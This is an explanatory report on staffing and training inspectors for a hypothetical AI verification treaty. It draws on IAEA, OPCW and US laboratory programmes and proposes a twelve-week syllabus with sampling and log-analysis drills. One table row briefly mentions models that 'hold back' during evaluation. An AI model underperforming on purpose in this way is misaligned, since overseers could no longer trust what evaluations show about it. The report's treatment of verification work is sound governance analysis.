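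The IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) offers up to nine places. Governments nominate the candidates, who need only a first degree in science or engineering, although two years of work or graduate study help. Trainees study nuclear physics, radiation protection, radiochemistry, nuclear plant operation and the principles of safeguards, mostly in Vienna but also at facilities in other countries. The IAEA pays them roughly €17,000 over eight months and covers their flights and medical insurance.

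A traineeship does not guarantee a job. Both the candidate and the nominating government must acknowledge this in writing, and former trainees compete for vacancies with everyone else. Neither IAEA description says how many of them became inspectors. The traineeship is also too small to staff the inspectorate. Even if all nine graduates a year joined, it would take about thirty years to fill the corps of some 275 inspectors that the IAEA had in the early 2020s. The traineeship can slightly change the mix of nationalities, but experienced professionals have to fill most of the posts.

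The OPCW runs a larger scheme for chemistry. Its Associate Programme took 32 people from 32 countries in 2019, and nearly 500 people from 121 countries had taken part since 2000 (OPCW 2019). The nine-week programme starts with an introductory week in The Hague. Associates then study chemical engineering and plant operation at the University of Surrey in England, and afterwards work with mentors at large chemical factories. The programme mainly aims to strengthen member states' economies and technical skills, as the Chemical Weapons Convention promises. Its graduates are more likely to help their own governments and companies comply with the convention than to become inspectors. An AI treaty would need such people too, because someone in each country would have to prepare an accurate declaration.

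The IAEA has also added routes for people at the start of their careers. *Supporting future nuclear safeguards professionals*, by Farnaz Alimehri and Nicula-Golovei, describes internships, junior posts under agreements with member states, and a fellowship programme that has supported up to 150 women a year since 2020, depending on funds. The route can be long. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, Alimehri recounts that the agency rejected her first application after her master's degree, and that she worked at a national laboratory in the United States before obtaining a junior post on her second attempt.

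### How the United States built a supply of specialists

American officials worried that their specialists in international safeguards were ageing. A staffing study completed in 2010 estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of these specialists were 44 or younger. It projected that more than 80 per cent of the specialists at the national laboratories would have retired or resigned by 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear weapons and for work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, had already launched the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative to find successors. *2013 Snapshot of NGSI Human Capital Development and Future Roadmap* (Scholz, Dewji and colleagues, 2013) describes how the initiative worked.

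The initiative reached students before they had chosen a career. Laboratory specialists gave guest lectures at universities, usually nearby ones with strong engineering schools, and helped professors write courses. Interested students could then spend a summer on a safeguards project with a mentor. More than 80 per cent of these interns also took a course lasting one to three weeks, and a third came back for another internship. Graduate fellowships covered one to four years of study and required a thesis related to safeguards. From 2011, laboratories could keep good interns after their master's degrees while the interns looked for permanent posts.

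The number of students depended on funding. The initiative had 50 interns in 2008 and 110 in 2009, then between 50 and 100 a year, and fewer than 40 in 2013 after federal budget cuts. Professionals who took the courses wanted more mid-career training, because three of the four most widely attended courses were mainly for students and beginners. An AI programme that recruits engineers from industry would need mid-career courses from its first year.

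Scholz and colleagues call the number of interns who stayed in the field encouraging but give no percentage. The NNSA does publish results for a separate, broader fellowship, which places graduates in its offices for a year. In one recent class, 237 people applied, 59 started and 50 finished. The NNSA reports that 76 per cent of fellows accepted jobs tied to national security and 32 per cent joined the NNSA itself. The next class drew 333 applicants, the highest number to that date, according to the NNSA. These are good results for a recruiter, but people who apply already want to work in national security, so many of them might have found similar jobs without the fellowship.

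The Keepin Summer Program at Los Alamos National Laboratory takes students for eight weeks, most of which they spend on a research project with a member of staff. The laboratory's *Dr. G. Robert Keepin Nonproliferation Science Summer School* also lists weekly seminars, tours and practical training in its safeguards facility. The organisers hoped for 20 to 25 students in 2025, according to the New Mexico Consortium's *Time to apply for the Dr. G. Robert Keepin Nonproliferation Science Summer*. The program began in 2014 according to Summerscales (2026), in *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*, but in 2017 according to another page from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

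The Keepin students come from the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a group of universities that the NNSA set up to train nuclear security specialists and do research with the national laboratories, according to Berkeley Lab's *Education and Outreach*. The University of Michigan leads another consortium, for monitoring and verification. These consortia give professors research money, students access to equipment that no campus could own, and laboratories an early look at possible recruits. Los Alamos has also hired people who first came to take its measurement courses.

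### Courses in policy and courses in measurement

In 2008 the NNSA tested two ways of introducing students to safeguards. Dreicer, Anzelon and colleagues reported on both in *FY 2008 Next Generation Safeguards Initiative International Safeguards Education and Training* (2008).

Texas A&M University and Los Alamos taught nuclear measurement to 28 students from 12 universities, most of them in natural science or engineering. Students at Los Alamos worked there full-time for about three months and received 56 hours of technical training. Sixteen 75-minute lectures covered subjects such as gamma rays, neutrons, statistics and the inspection of enrichment plants. Students also spent a week on exercises in measuring uranium and plutonium. Interns at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California followed the lectures by video but had to travel to Los Alamos for the exercises.

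The Monterey Institute of International Studies and Livermore ran a two-week policy course for 16 students. Its twenty lectures and two exercises covered the history of safeguards, the negotiation of agreements, the discoveries in Iraq and how to evaluate information about a whole state. Most participants were finishing or had just finished master's degrees in nonproliferation. Four went on to two-month internships at Livermore. At the end of the summer, 20 students from the two programmes met to present their projects to each other, and Dreicer and colleagues considered the meeting a notable success.

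A graduate of the Texas course could measure a sample but might not know what the IAEA had a right to ask for. A Monterey graduate had the opposite problem. Both would have been useful to an inspectorate in different posts, but neither had the years of experience the IAEA then required.

A week-long policy course leaves little time for measurement. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training institute, held a five-day course in February 2023 with British government funding. The timetable in VCDNP's *Safeguards for Policymakers* (2023) gives 90 minutes to all the inspector's tools, from radiation measurements to satellite images. Participants also toured the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, studied cases of non-compliance, and heard from Ghanaian, Egyptian and Finnish regulators. A diplomat could learn enough in such a week to follow an inspection report,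 but not to write one. One speaker was David Peranteau, a team leader in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards. A master's student of the same name had taken the Monterey course fifteen years earlier.

Candidates can first learn the vocabulary online. Texas A&M's nuclear security institute, NSSPI, has offered *Introduction to Nuclear Safeguards* (2024), a module that takes about three hours and has no entry requirements.

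The Monterey degree will soon end because Middlebury College, which owns the institute, decided in August 2025 to close its graduate programmes there, including nonproliferation and terrorism studies. Enrolment had kept falling and the operating deficits had become unsustainable, according to WAMC's *Middlebury College announces elimination of graduate programs at its Monterey California campus* (2025). The last online master's programmes will end in August 2027, but Middlebury will keep the institute's research centre on nonproliferation. Middlebury's notice to new students also lists a newly established Monterey institute at Soka University. The closure is a warning to anyone planning a degree in AI verification that an established specialist school can fail when it depends on students' fees. A government paid for the laboratory programmes, but they also suffered when its budget shrank.

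### Who could apply for AI verification work in 2026

Several fellowships prepare people for research on AI governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley, have placed fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. Some fellows work on technical AI governance, which covers the tools that rules on AI would need, such as chip registers or ways to prove what a chip computed. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, has taught shorter online courses on AI safety and governance.

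Most of this resembles the Monterey course more than the one at Los Alamos. A fellow can write a good paper on chip inventories without opening a server. Fellows who run experiments on AI models are the exception, because they practise some of the skills a model-evaluation examiner would need.

The two-day Uppsala research event approached the shortage from the arms control side, bringing together about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the results to propose a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, supported by a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. A short event can attract people to a subject, as the American guest lectures did, but participants would then need a way to continue, and nobody yet offers the equivalent of a summer at Los Alamos.

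Industry has far more people with practical skills. Data-centre technicians replace servers, trace cables and keep inventories every day. Chip engineers can tell what a processor can do, and security specialists know how someone might falsify a log or steal a cryptographic key. Some have already been introduced to nuclear safeguards through the internship at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which accepts students of computer science and cybersecurity as well as nuclear engineering, according to PNNL's *Safeguards Internship Program*.

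AI auditors would bring the habit of checking someone else's claims. Two American state measures, California's AB 1405 and Illinois' SB 315, create roles for them, and the California measure concerns enrolling auditors with the state. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator who spends a year inside a developer will learn which records it keeps and whom to ask about a gap in them, which are hard to teach in a classroom.

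Commercial auditors may hope for another contract from the company they are examining, and neither they nor embedded evaluators have had to deal with a government that orders its companies to hide something. An inspectorate could hire them for their knowledge of developers, but it would have to teach them to work with an uncooperative host and keep them away from former clients.

### Pay and length of service

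Salaries will limit who applies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who develop frontier AI. In a 2024 vacancy notice, the IAEA offered a tax-free starting salary of about $102,000, including a cost-of-living adjustment. Even with the tax exemption, an engineer earning $500,000 would give up most of her income.

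The pay gap matters less for hardware inspectors, because data-centre technicians earn less than frontier engineers. It matters most for training-run analysts and model-evaluation examiners. An inspectorate could fill these two roles by borrowing people from universities, companies or government institutes for two or three years. They would arrive with recent knowledge and leave before it became outdated. But anyone who expected to return to an AI company would have a reason not to offend it.

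Short service also means constant recruitment. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it already loses expertise as a result. An AI inspectorate of 200 people would have to replace about 29 of them a year with a seven-year limit, and about 67 with three-year terms. If it accepted one applicant in four, as the NNSA fellowship did in the class described above, it would need about 115 applicants a year in the first case and nearly 270 in the second. A sensible compromise would be long contracts for hardware inspectors and information analysts, whose methods change slowly, and short ones for the roles closest to AI research.

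### What a conversion course must add

The table compares seven backgrounds with the tasks of an AI inspector. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has yet tested people from these backgrounds in a trial inspection.

| Background | Tasks it largely covers | What a conversion course must add |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Chip inventory, cabling limits, checking that a site is switched off | Random sampling, evidence handling, inspection rights, report writing |
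| Chip engineer | Proof that a chip is genuine, judging what a chip can compute | Work on site, treaty definitions, interviews |
| Machine-learning engineer | Accounting for chip-hours, re-running training | Detection of forged records, protection of the host's secrets, neutrality |
| Security specialist | Altered logs, confirming that the tested model is in use | How training runs work, staying within a narrow mandate |
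| AI auditor or evaluator | Repeating safety tests, interviews | Uncooperative hosts, models that hold back, independence from former clients |
| AI governance fellow | Treaty rules, tracing chips, open sources | Practice with servers, networks and real records |
| Nuclear or chemical inspector | Sampling, interviews, evidence handling, reports | Chips, networks, training runs |

Data-centre technicians need the least technical training for the job an inspectorate would have to fill first. They mostly need to learn procedure, which existing inspectorates already know how to teach. AI governance fellows fit best at headquarters. Sending them to inspect a data centre after a few weeks of lectures would recreate the gap between policy and measurement.

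An AI course could borrow its format from the 2008 pilots. The Texas course spread its 56 hours of instruction over three months of supervised work, so students could apply what they had been taught. An AI version could place technicians and governance fellows together in a university's computing centre for a summer. Technicians would show the fellows how servers and cables fit together, and the fellows could explain what an agreement would allow an inspector to touch. The course could end with a joint report on a fictitious declaration. If hardly any technicians applied, the organisers would learn early that they had to offer better pay or recruit elsewhere.

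### Candidates from countries without frontier AI

Few countries have companies that train frontier models. If an inspectorate hired only people who had done this work, many of its staff would come from the United States and China, the countries it would most need to inspect. Other governments would have reason to doubt its neutrality, and the United States and China would distrust each other's inspectors.

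The nuclear precedent is encouraging but limited. Eighteen years after the IAEA began its traineeship, more than a third of inspectors in its operations divisions came from developing countries. The traineeship may have contributed to this, but the agency was also recruiting widely in other ways. Access is another difference, because a young engineer from a country without reactors could visit a foreign plant, while AI developers have strong commercial reasons to keep trainees away from their newest models.

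Most hardware tasks do not require frontier AI experience. Many countries have commercial data centres or a university supercomputer, and someone who has maintained ordinary servers in Nairobi or Santiago can learn to inspect AI servers. Information analysts can work anywhere, using company records and satellite images. Fewer candidates can re-run large training runs or test advanced models, and a traineeship in those skills would have to provide computing time as well as lessons.

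An AI traineeship could, like the IAEA's, require a first degree and a government's nomination, and it could give preference to candidates from countries without frontier developers. At the IAEA's current rates, stipends for 20 people over eight months would cost about €350,000, excluding travel, teaching and computing time. People who complete the traineeship would still be too inexperienced to lead an inspection. They would need a few years with a data-centre operator or a regulator at home to gain the experience the IAEA requires of its own inspectors. A government that wants them in the first intake of inspectors would therefore have to nominate them for the traineeship well before a treaty is signed.

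## The basic inspector course and supervised first inspections

The IAEA's 2010 recruits included a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, a Nigerian who had worked for British Nuclear Fuels and an engineer with twenty years at Indonesia's nuclear energy agency. *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (Louise Potterton, IAEA Bulletin, 2010) describes the three-month course they took with ten others. The engineer said the legal side of safeguards and the way inspectors carry out their checks had been new. The physicist found that by the end everyone spoke "the language of the safeguards inspectors". An AI inspectorate would need a similar course to give data-centre technicians, machine-learning engineers and former auditors a shared understanding of its rules and inspection methods.

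### The IAEA's introductory course

In 2001 the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards lasted ten weeks. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency wanted the course to bring all recruits to a common level of knowledge about the nuclear fuel cycle and the agency's duties. Recruits also learned to audit a plant's accounts of its nuclear material, use seals and cameras, and measure material without opening the container.

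Zahradnik's *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (2011) contains the slides for an early unit of the course. Recruits first learn about the agency's legal powers, then about the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. They also learn that the agency should detect a loss within a month for plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. The slides then cover the steps of an inspection, in which inspectors examine the records, count and identify the items, and make their own measurements.

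Zahradnik's slides include two plans of the Iraqi research centre at Tuwaitha. One marks the reactors and the fuel laboratory that Iraq had declared before 1991, and the other includes the buildings where Iraq secretly worked on enrichment and weapon design. Recruits can see how close the declared reactors were to the hidden work. On a later slide, Zahradnik warns them that visual observation "challenges your professional competence", because they have to follow an industrial process, compare it with the declaration and ask about anything that doesn't fit. The next unit covers the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and how the IAEA evaluates a state as a whole.

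The class of 2010 took written and oral tests. In one multiple-choice question, students had to identify the correct statements about the Additional Protocol, and the examiner went through the answers with the class afterwards. A written test suits this subject well, since an inspector who misremembers her rights may demand more access than she is entitled to or accept less, but it cannot show whether she would notice a damaged seal.

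Recruits carry out an inspection exercise at a nuclear power plant. In 2001 the exercise followed the course and took place at a light-water reactor, the most common type. Instructors gave the recruits an overview of the plant and its accounting system. The recruits then audited the records, checked fresh and spent fuel, worked with the seals and cameras, and documented everything as they would on a normal inspection. In 2010 the course ended with such an exercise at an operating plant. Reactors are a sensible place to start because their fuel comes in assemblies that a beginner can count one by one, while fuel factories also handle powders and liquids.

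The course took ten weeks in 2001. By 2024 it took six months and had ten modules, and 15 new inspectors completed it in the year to June, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024). Part of the increase in length may come from a difference in counting, because the ten weeks did not include the reactor exercise. The IAEA reported 11 graduates in the following year, with another 11 recruits starting in March 2025. It held three comprehensive inspection exercises in each of those years.

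The IAEA relies heavily on member states to provide instructors and access to facilities for this training. In the year to June 2025, it gave 78 sessions of its staff courses, 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member states. An AI inspectorate would need the same help from data centre owners, who may be less willing to give it.

### From the exercise to unsupervised work

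After the exercise, new inspectors go into the field with more experienced colleagues. Therese Renis, an inspector who taught part of the course in 2010, said it could not teach recruits everything but could give them the skills to begin. Inspectors learn the rest through frequent practice. At that time, they travelled for up to 100 days a year, sometimes for four weeks at a stretch.

Within a year or two, inspectors return to the classroom. Some courses deal with plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as fuel factories, where a missing kilogram is harder to notice than a missing fuel assembly. Others, including one at Los Alamos, teach measurement. This order makes sense because inspectors who have already struggled with a real plant's accounts know which questions to ask in class.

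The IAEA also gives inspectors responsibility in stages. According to one of its vacancy notices, an inspector at the lower grade may take charge of a facility's or a country's file only "after appropriate training and mentoring". An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, so that graduates of the basic course may collect evidence but someone else interprets it at first.

### The OPCW's course and its seven-year limit

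The OPCW trains its recruits faster. One 13-week course prepared 12 chemical production technologists and specialists in chemical weapons and munitions (OPCW, 2016). The next courses with available figures lasted 14 weeks for seven recruits (OPCW, 2020) and 12 weeks for ten (OPCW, 2021).

In 2016 the recruits studied all aspects of the OPCW's verification work and took part in practical exercises and mock inspections. They learned to work in toxic areas, identify chemical agents and check the activities of the chemical industry. The OPCW then declared them fully qualified to conduct inspections. It sends inspectors out in teams, so being qualified did not mean working alone. The OPCW offers no public measure of how ready the recruits were.

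Eight countries supported the course in 2016, six in 2020 and five in 2021, but only Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States supported it all three times. Contributions in 2016 included training sites and expert instructors. When hosts change this often, instructors have to adapt the exercises to new sites, and one class's results are hard to compare with another's.

The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years of service, and better teaching cannot make up for the experience it loses as a result. An inspector who spends 13 weeks on the course and another nine months under supervision has six years of independent work left. If the organisation recruits evenly and everyone serves the full term, the average inspector has served for three and a half years. If it takes five years to become a good team leader, only two inspectors in seven can lead a team, and each has at most two years left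 to pass on what she knows.

Knowledge of rare cases is the most easily lost when inspectors leave. An inspector who once uncovered a false set of accounts will remember how the operator behaved, which a written report seldom captures fully. At the 2021 graduation, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias told the new inspectors that they would have to pass their knowledge to the next generation. They have to do so quickly because of the seven-year limit on their service.

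The seven-year limit also brings in newcomers with recent industry experience and gives inspectors less time to grow too friendly with the people they inspect. But skill in questioning a host or handling evidence does not go out of date in seven years. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt a few instructors from the limit and have departing inspectors spend their last three months teaching.

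A limit on how long inspectors can serve also affects how many courses an inspectorate must run. One class of seven to twelve people a year can sustain a corps of 49 to 84 inspectors if they all stay for seven years. An AI inspectorate of 200 would need about 29 recruits a year, and therefore at least three classes of that size.

### A twelve-week syllabus for AI inspectors

The syllabus in the table is a proposal, and no inspectorate has taught it. Its length follows the OPCW's course. The tests draw on the task list for AI inspectors given earlier, and the pass marks are illustrative.

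| Weeks | Subject | Exercise | Test | Task it prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treaty law and inspectors' rights | The host refuses to open a room, and trainees decide from the treaty text what they may demand | Written paper and ten-minute oral, with no mistakes about rights of access | All inspections on site |
| 2–3 | Chips, servers and networks | Take apart a retired server and trace the cables in a rack | Find one added cable and one changed switch setting | Checking limits on links between chips |
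| 4–5 | How training runs work and what records they leave | Train a small model, interrupt it and resume from a saved copy | Sort twenty sets of records into training and inference without missing a training run | Re-running part of a declared run |
| 6–7 | Inventory, seals and tamper checks | Draw a random sample, read serial numbers and attach seals | Among twenty seals, find the three that instructors opened and clear the two damaged by accident | Reconciling the chip inventory |
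| 8–9 | Log analysis | Compare a register of computing jobs with power and network records | Come within 5 per cent of the true number of unexplained chip-hours | Accounting for chip-hours |
| 10 | Interviewing, observation and reporting | Question an instructor who plays the site manager | Find a planted contradiction without suggesting an answer, and write it up so that a stranger can follow it | Interviewing staff |
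| 11–12 | Final mock inspection | Inspect a working data centre for five days | Joint report, then an individual oral before a panel that plays the host state | All tasks of the hardware inspector, and chip accounting |

Trainees learn the law first because they need it in every later exercise. When a trainee opens a server, for example, instructors can ask whether the treaty allowed it. Trainees who learn the law last may already be in the habit of opening whatever interests them.

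In weeks 4 and 5, trainees learn what a training run leaves behind. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, records when the run started and which chips it used. Developers also save copies of the model so that they can resume training after a fault. A model with a billion weights commonly takes up about 2 gigabytes when it runs, but a copy saved for resuming training often takes 12 or more. The saved copy is larger because it also holds a more precise version of the weights and the running averages used to adjust them. Trainees can check these sizes on their own small model. If a site claims only to run models for customers, a disc full of such copies would be a good reason to ask more questions. Instructors should also ask trainees who could have altered each record, since an operator can edit the scheduler's log more easily than the electricity company's meter readings.

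An AI inspectorate could borrow teachers for its training on seals. ABACC (2025), the inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina run jointly, held a theoretical and practical course on seals and surveillance, with laboratory exercises. The IAEA is replacing its old metal seal with one that inspectors can verify on site, so they need to send fewer back to Vienna. This saves time, but it means that inspectors at the container, rather than a laboratory, must judge whether a seal is intact. An AI course should therefore give trainees scratched, dirty and carelessly fitted seals to examine, as well as seals that someone has opened.

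Log analysis needs a longer exercise. Suppose a borrowed cluster has 64 chips and runs for a week, which makes 10,752 chip-hours. The register accounts for 10,100 of them, so 652 seem unexplained. But the instructors have planted two entries that list the same 32 chips for the same 20 hours. The rules allow only one job on a chip at a time, so one entry must be false. Removing it adds 640 chip-hours to the gap, which makes the correct answer 1,292. A trainee who trusts the register and simply subtracts its total will report about half the real gap, even if her arithmetic is correct.

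In week 10, the instructor who plays the site manager should be helpful, tired and slightly vague, as real managers often are. If every manager in training is hostile, trainees will learn to treat hostility as the sign of a violation. The trainee's report is the other half of the test. A colleague who was not at the interview must be able to tell from it what the manager said, what the trainee saw and what she inferred.

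The final exercise should take place in a working data centre, where customers' jobs keep running, technicians replace parts and the inventory changes while trainees are counting. The IAEA uses a working reactor for the same reason. A university's computing centre would do. Trainees should spend five days on site and the following week on the report and the oral examination, in which the panel should challenge the findings as a host government would.

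Twelve weeks is probably enough for hardware inspectors but too short for training-run analysts, who would need several more months of supervised practice with re-runs. The syllabus teaches model-evaluation examiners only the basics shared by all inspectors, because researchers haven't yet settled most of the methods these examiners would use.

### The sampling drill

In weeks 6 and 7, each trainee works through the same sampling problem. A site declares 10,000 chips, and 100 of them are worthless boards with copied labels. How many chips must the team check if it accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing every false one? The answer comes from this formula:

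n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The number of items to check is n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), where N is the number of items held, d is the number of false items, and b is the accepted chance of missing every false item. With N = 10,000, d = 100 and b = 0.05, b^(1/d) is about 0.9705, so n is 10,000 × 0.0295, or about 295.

The formula is based on the chance that a random sample misses every false item. If the team draws n of the N items, any one false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of being missed. If the d false items are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are missed is (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. The items are not fully independent, because each false item missed slightly raises the chance that the next one is drawn. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, the rule for drawing without replacement, and gives 294, so the formula gives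 a slightly larger sample than necessary. For the 2,500 servers discussed earlier, this formula gives 348, while the simpler one, which ignores the size of the stock, gives roughly 370.

Trainees then change one number at a time. With ten false chips, the sample rises to about 2,590, and with a single false chip it rises to 9,500. If the site holds 20,000 chips and 200 are false, the sample is still about 297. Most beginners expect the size of the site to matter more than it does.

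They also have to work out how to set d, since no inspector knows in advance how many chips are false. In nuclear safeguards, d is the number of items that add up to one significant quantity. For low-enriched uranium, that quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so if each drum in a store contains 1.5 kilograms, d is 50. For AI chips, d would follow from the treaty's limit on training runs, as in the earlier example with 160 chips.

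The formula rests on four assumptions, and the drill should break each of them in turn:

- The list is complete. A chip that the operator left off the list can never be drawn.
- The draw is random, and the operator cannot predict it or exchange items afterwards.
- A false item is wholly false. A server missing one chip out of eight is harder to notice than an empty casing.
- The inspector recognises every false item that she checks.

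If 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 servers of eight, a random sample of 295 chips would require the team to open about 266 servers, usually to read just one chip in each. It would be better to sample whole servers. Because 100 false chips fit into 13 servers, the team must then plan for d = 13 and N = 1,250, which gives 258 servers, slightly fewer than before, and it can read all eight chips in each. At five minutes per server, four people need between five and six hours. Finding this solution unaided shows that a trainee understands the formula and has not just memorized it, as someone who answers 295 may have.

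### One common course or separate tracks

The IAEA puts all its new inspectors through one introductory course and offers more specialised courses later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants, also starts its reactor inspectors at a basic level, where they learn about the agency's role, their own role and the technology they will inspect. It has separate programmes for other jobs. Inspectors of nuclear storage and transport, for example, complete their own qualification journal, which sets out the minimum training they need.

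A common course benefits a small inspectorate. If 11 recruits, the number in the IAEA's latest class, were divided evenly among four AI roles, each track would have only two or three people but would still need instructors and equipment. Colleagues who have trained together can also check each other's work. For example, a hardware inspector who knows what a saved model looks like can tell the analyst that a disc is worth examining.

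A technician who has serviced servers for ten years will learn little from taking one apart in week 2, and a machine-learning engineer will learn little in week 4. Bored experts sometimes make good assistant instructors, but they may also decide that the whole course is beneath them and stop listening when it turns to evidence.

A single course with tests at the start would be best for a first class. Anyone who passed the test for a technical block would skip its lessons and either help teach them or study a subject they were weaker in. Everyone should take treaty law, sampling, interviewing and the final inspection, because few candidates will have done this work under a treaty before. Separate tracks could follow once the inspectorate had watched its first graduates at work and knew what the training for each role lacked.

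The tracks would need a clear way to record what each person has learned. For inspectors of nuclear material accounts, the NRC assigns 30 hours to one study activity on the regulations, names the texts and states how it will evaluate the inspector afterwards. An AI inspectorate could describe its training blocks the same way, which would also let a university or national agency teach some of them to a common standard.

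### How first inspections expose weak teaching

An AI inspectorate's first class would have no experienced colleagues to learn from. The inspectorate could borrow supervisors in pairs, with a serving or former IAEA or OPCW inspector overseeing procedure and a data-centre auditor overseeing the technical work. The trainees would teach each supervisor the other's half of the job. On their first visit, to a site whose owner had volunteered, trainees would watch and keep their own notes. On the next two visits, they would do the work while a supervisor repeated part of it. On the fourth, each trainee would lead one task, such as the chip inventory.

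The supervisor has to repeat enough of the work to notice mistakes. If a trainee misreads 2 per cent of serial numbers, rereading 30 gives the supervisor only a 45 per cent chance of finding any error. She would have to reread 150 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. This is tedious, but it is only necessary on the first few inspections.

A sample is less reliable if the inspector fails to recognise some of the false chips in it. In the drill, checking 295 chips left a 5 per cent chance of missing all 100 false ones, assuming the inspector recognised every false chip she checked. If she recognises only four out of five, that chance rises to about 9 per cent, and if she recognises half, it rises to about 23 per cent. She could compensate by checking 369 or 590 chips respectively, but only if her misses are random. If the course never showed her a certain kind of forged label, she may accept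 every chip that carries it, however large the sample.

False alarms matter just as much. A sample of 295 chips would contain about three with false labels on average. If the inspector also misreads one genuine label in a hundred, she will wrongly report about three more chips, so about half of her accusations will be wrong.

The mistakes that supervisors see will often point to a particular week of the course:

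| What happens on the inspection | Probable gap in the teaching |
|---|---|
| The trainee opens a cabinet outside the agreed area, or gives way when the host refuses legitimate access | Treaty law, taught as text without disputes |
| She picks servers near the door instead of following the random list | Sampling, taught as arithmetic only |
| She reports a repaired server as a violation | Too few innocent differences in the exercises |
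| She accepts a register in which jobs overlap | Log exercises with records that were too clean |
| Her notes mix what she saw with what she suspects | Reports that no stranger had to read |

A mistake made by one trainee may be her own, but if seven out of twelve make it, the lesson is at fault. The instructors should then rewrite the lesson and call all twelve back for a day. To spot these patterns, supervisors have to record every trainee's errors in the same format, including errors they corrected on the spot.

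Existing inspectorates offer only a partial model for evaluating inspector training. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) requires refresher training and an evaluation of whether the programme works. The IAEA evaluated the effectiveness of selected courses in the year to June 2024, but its public report counts courses and graduates rather than mistakes in the field. The OPCW's announcements don't include how its graduates performed on their first inspections. So there is no public evidence that ten weeks, thirteen weeks or six months is the right length for a course. An AI inspectorate could gather some evidence from a single class by comparing trainees' test results with their performance on their first three inspections.

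## Practising measurements on real equipment in national laboratories

Within their first year, new IAEA inspectors spend two weeks measuring uranium and plutonium at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. At the end, instructors give them a list of declared items, and the inspectors decide which declarations to accept. The instructors know what each item contains, so the laboratory can calculate the typical error in inspectors' measurements. An AI inspectorate would need to know the typical error in its estimates of training runs, but so far it could only estimate that error from a few research papers, several of them about a single chip.

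### How Los Alamos came to train the inspectors

Older methods of analysis required removing nuclear material from a plant and sending it to a laboratory, which is too slow for most inspections. Bob Keepin, a physicist who had spent two years at the IAEA, returned to Los Alamos in 1966 and set up a programme to develop instruments for nondestructive assay. One of them, a battery-powered gamma-ray detector the size of a briefcase, was the IAEA's standard instrument for many years, according to Summerscales.

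The laboratory held its first course on using these instruments in 1973, with 20 participants. IAEA inspectors joined the following year, and in 1980 the laboratory began a separate course for them. Summerscales writes that this course has been compulsory for all new inspectors since then, but Ruch, Geist and colleagues (2024), who work for the programme, say in *50 years of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program at LANL* that "nearly every" new inspector has taken part. By 2023, the programme had held more than 400 courses for over 7,000 participants, including more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors.

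Trainees work with real plutonium and uranium, in metal, oxide and other forms. *Experts training experts* (Gibson, 2026) describes an exercise in which an instructor handed inspectors a small closed container that might hold plutonium. They had to identify the contents from a gamma-ray reading. The instructor told them the reading was difficult to analyse and asked what they would do. A simulated reading would include only the difficulties its programmer had thought of.

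The teachers developed the instruments or are experts in their use. They have cut open a neutron detector so that trainees can see how it works, and they place a radioactive source in cans of sand or plastic to show how packing changes a measurement. The developers also learn from the inspectors, who tell them about problems in the field while the instruments collect data.

Los Alamos also made the course easy to attend. It keeps the training material in a building where classes can run from 8:30 to 5:00 without hours of daily security checks, and it admits foreign nationals. The basic course for the wider public usually sells out within 24 hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (2026) lists further courses on heat measurement, advanced gamma-ray and neutron methods, and statistics.

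### What the trainees' measurements showed

To measure how enriched a uranium item is, an inspector measures the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at one particular energy. In a thick enough item, their intensity is proportional to the enrichment. She first calibrates the detector on items of known enrichment and then corrects for differences such as a thicker container wall.

To measure plutonium, an inspector counts neutrons. Nuclei of plutonium-240 split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the inspector can estimate how much plutonium is present by using a counter that registers neutrons arriving together. Alpha particles from the plutonium also produce single neutrons when they strike light elements such as oxygen. The known-alpha method assumes that the inspector can calculate how many of these single neutrons to expect. This works for pure plutonium, but impurities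 produce extra neutrons that make the calculation inaccurate.

The inspector then compares her result with the declaration:

percentage error = (measured value − declared value) ÷ declared value × 100

An inspector accepts a declared value if it differs from her measurement by no more than three times the "historical delta", the usual gap between the two for that method and material. Instructors at Los Alamos used to give each class an estimated delta. *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses* (Bonner, Geist and colleagues, 2009) replaced the estimates with figures calculated from five years of trainees' results.

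| Measurement | Historical delta (per cent) | Accepted gap (per cent) | Scatter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, sodium iodide detector | 3.47 | ±10.4 | 5.78 |
| Uranium enrichment, cadmium zinc telluride detector | 6.16 | ±18.5 | 6.62 |
| Pure plutonium, known-alpha method | 2.59 | ±7.8 | 5.53 |
| Pure plutonium, calibration curve | 6.77 | ±20.3 | 10.31 |
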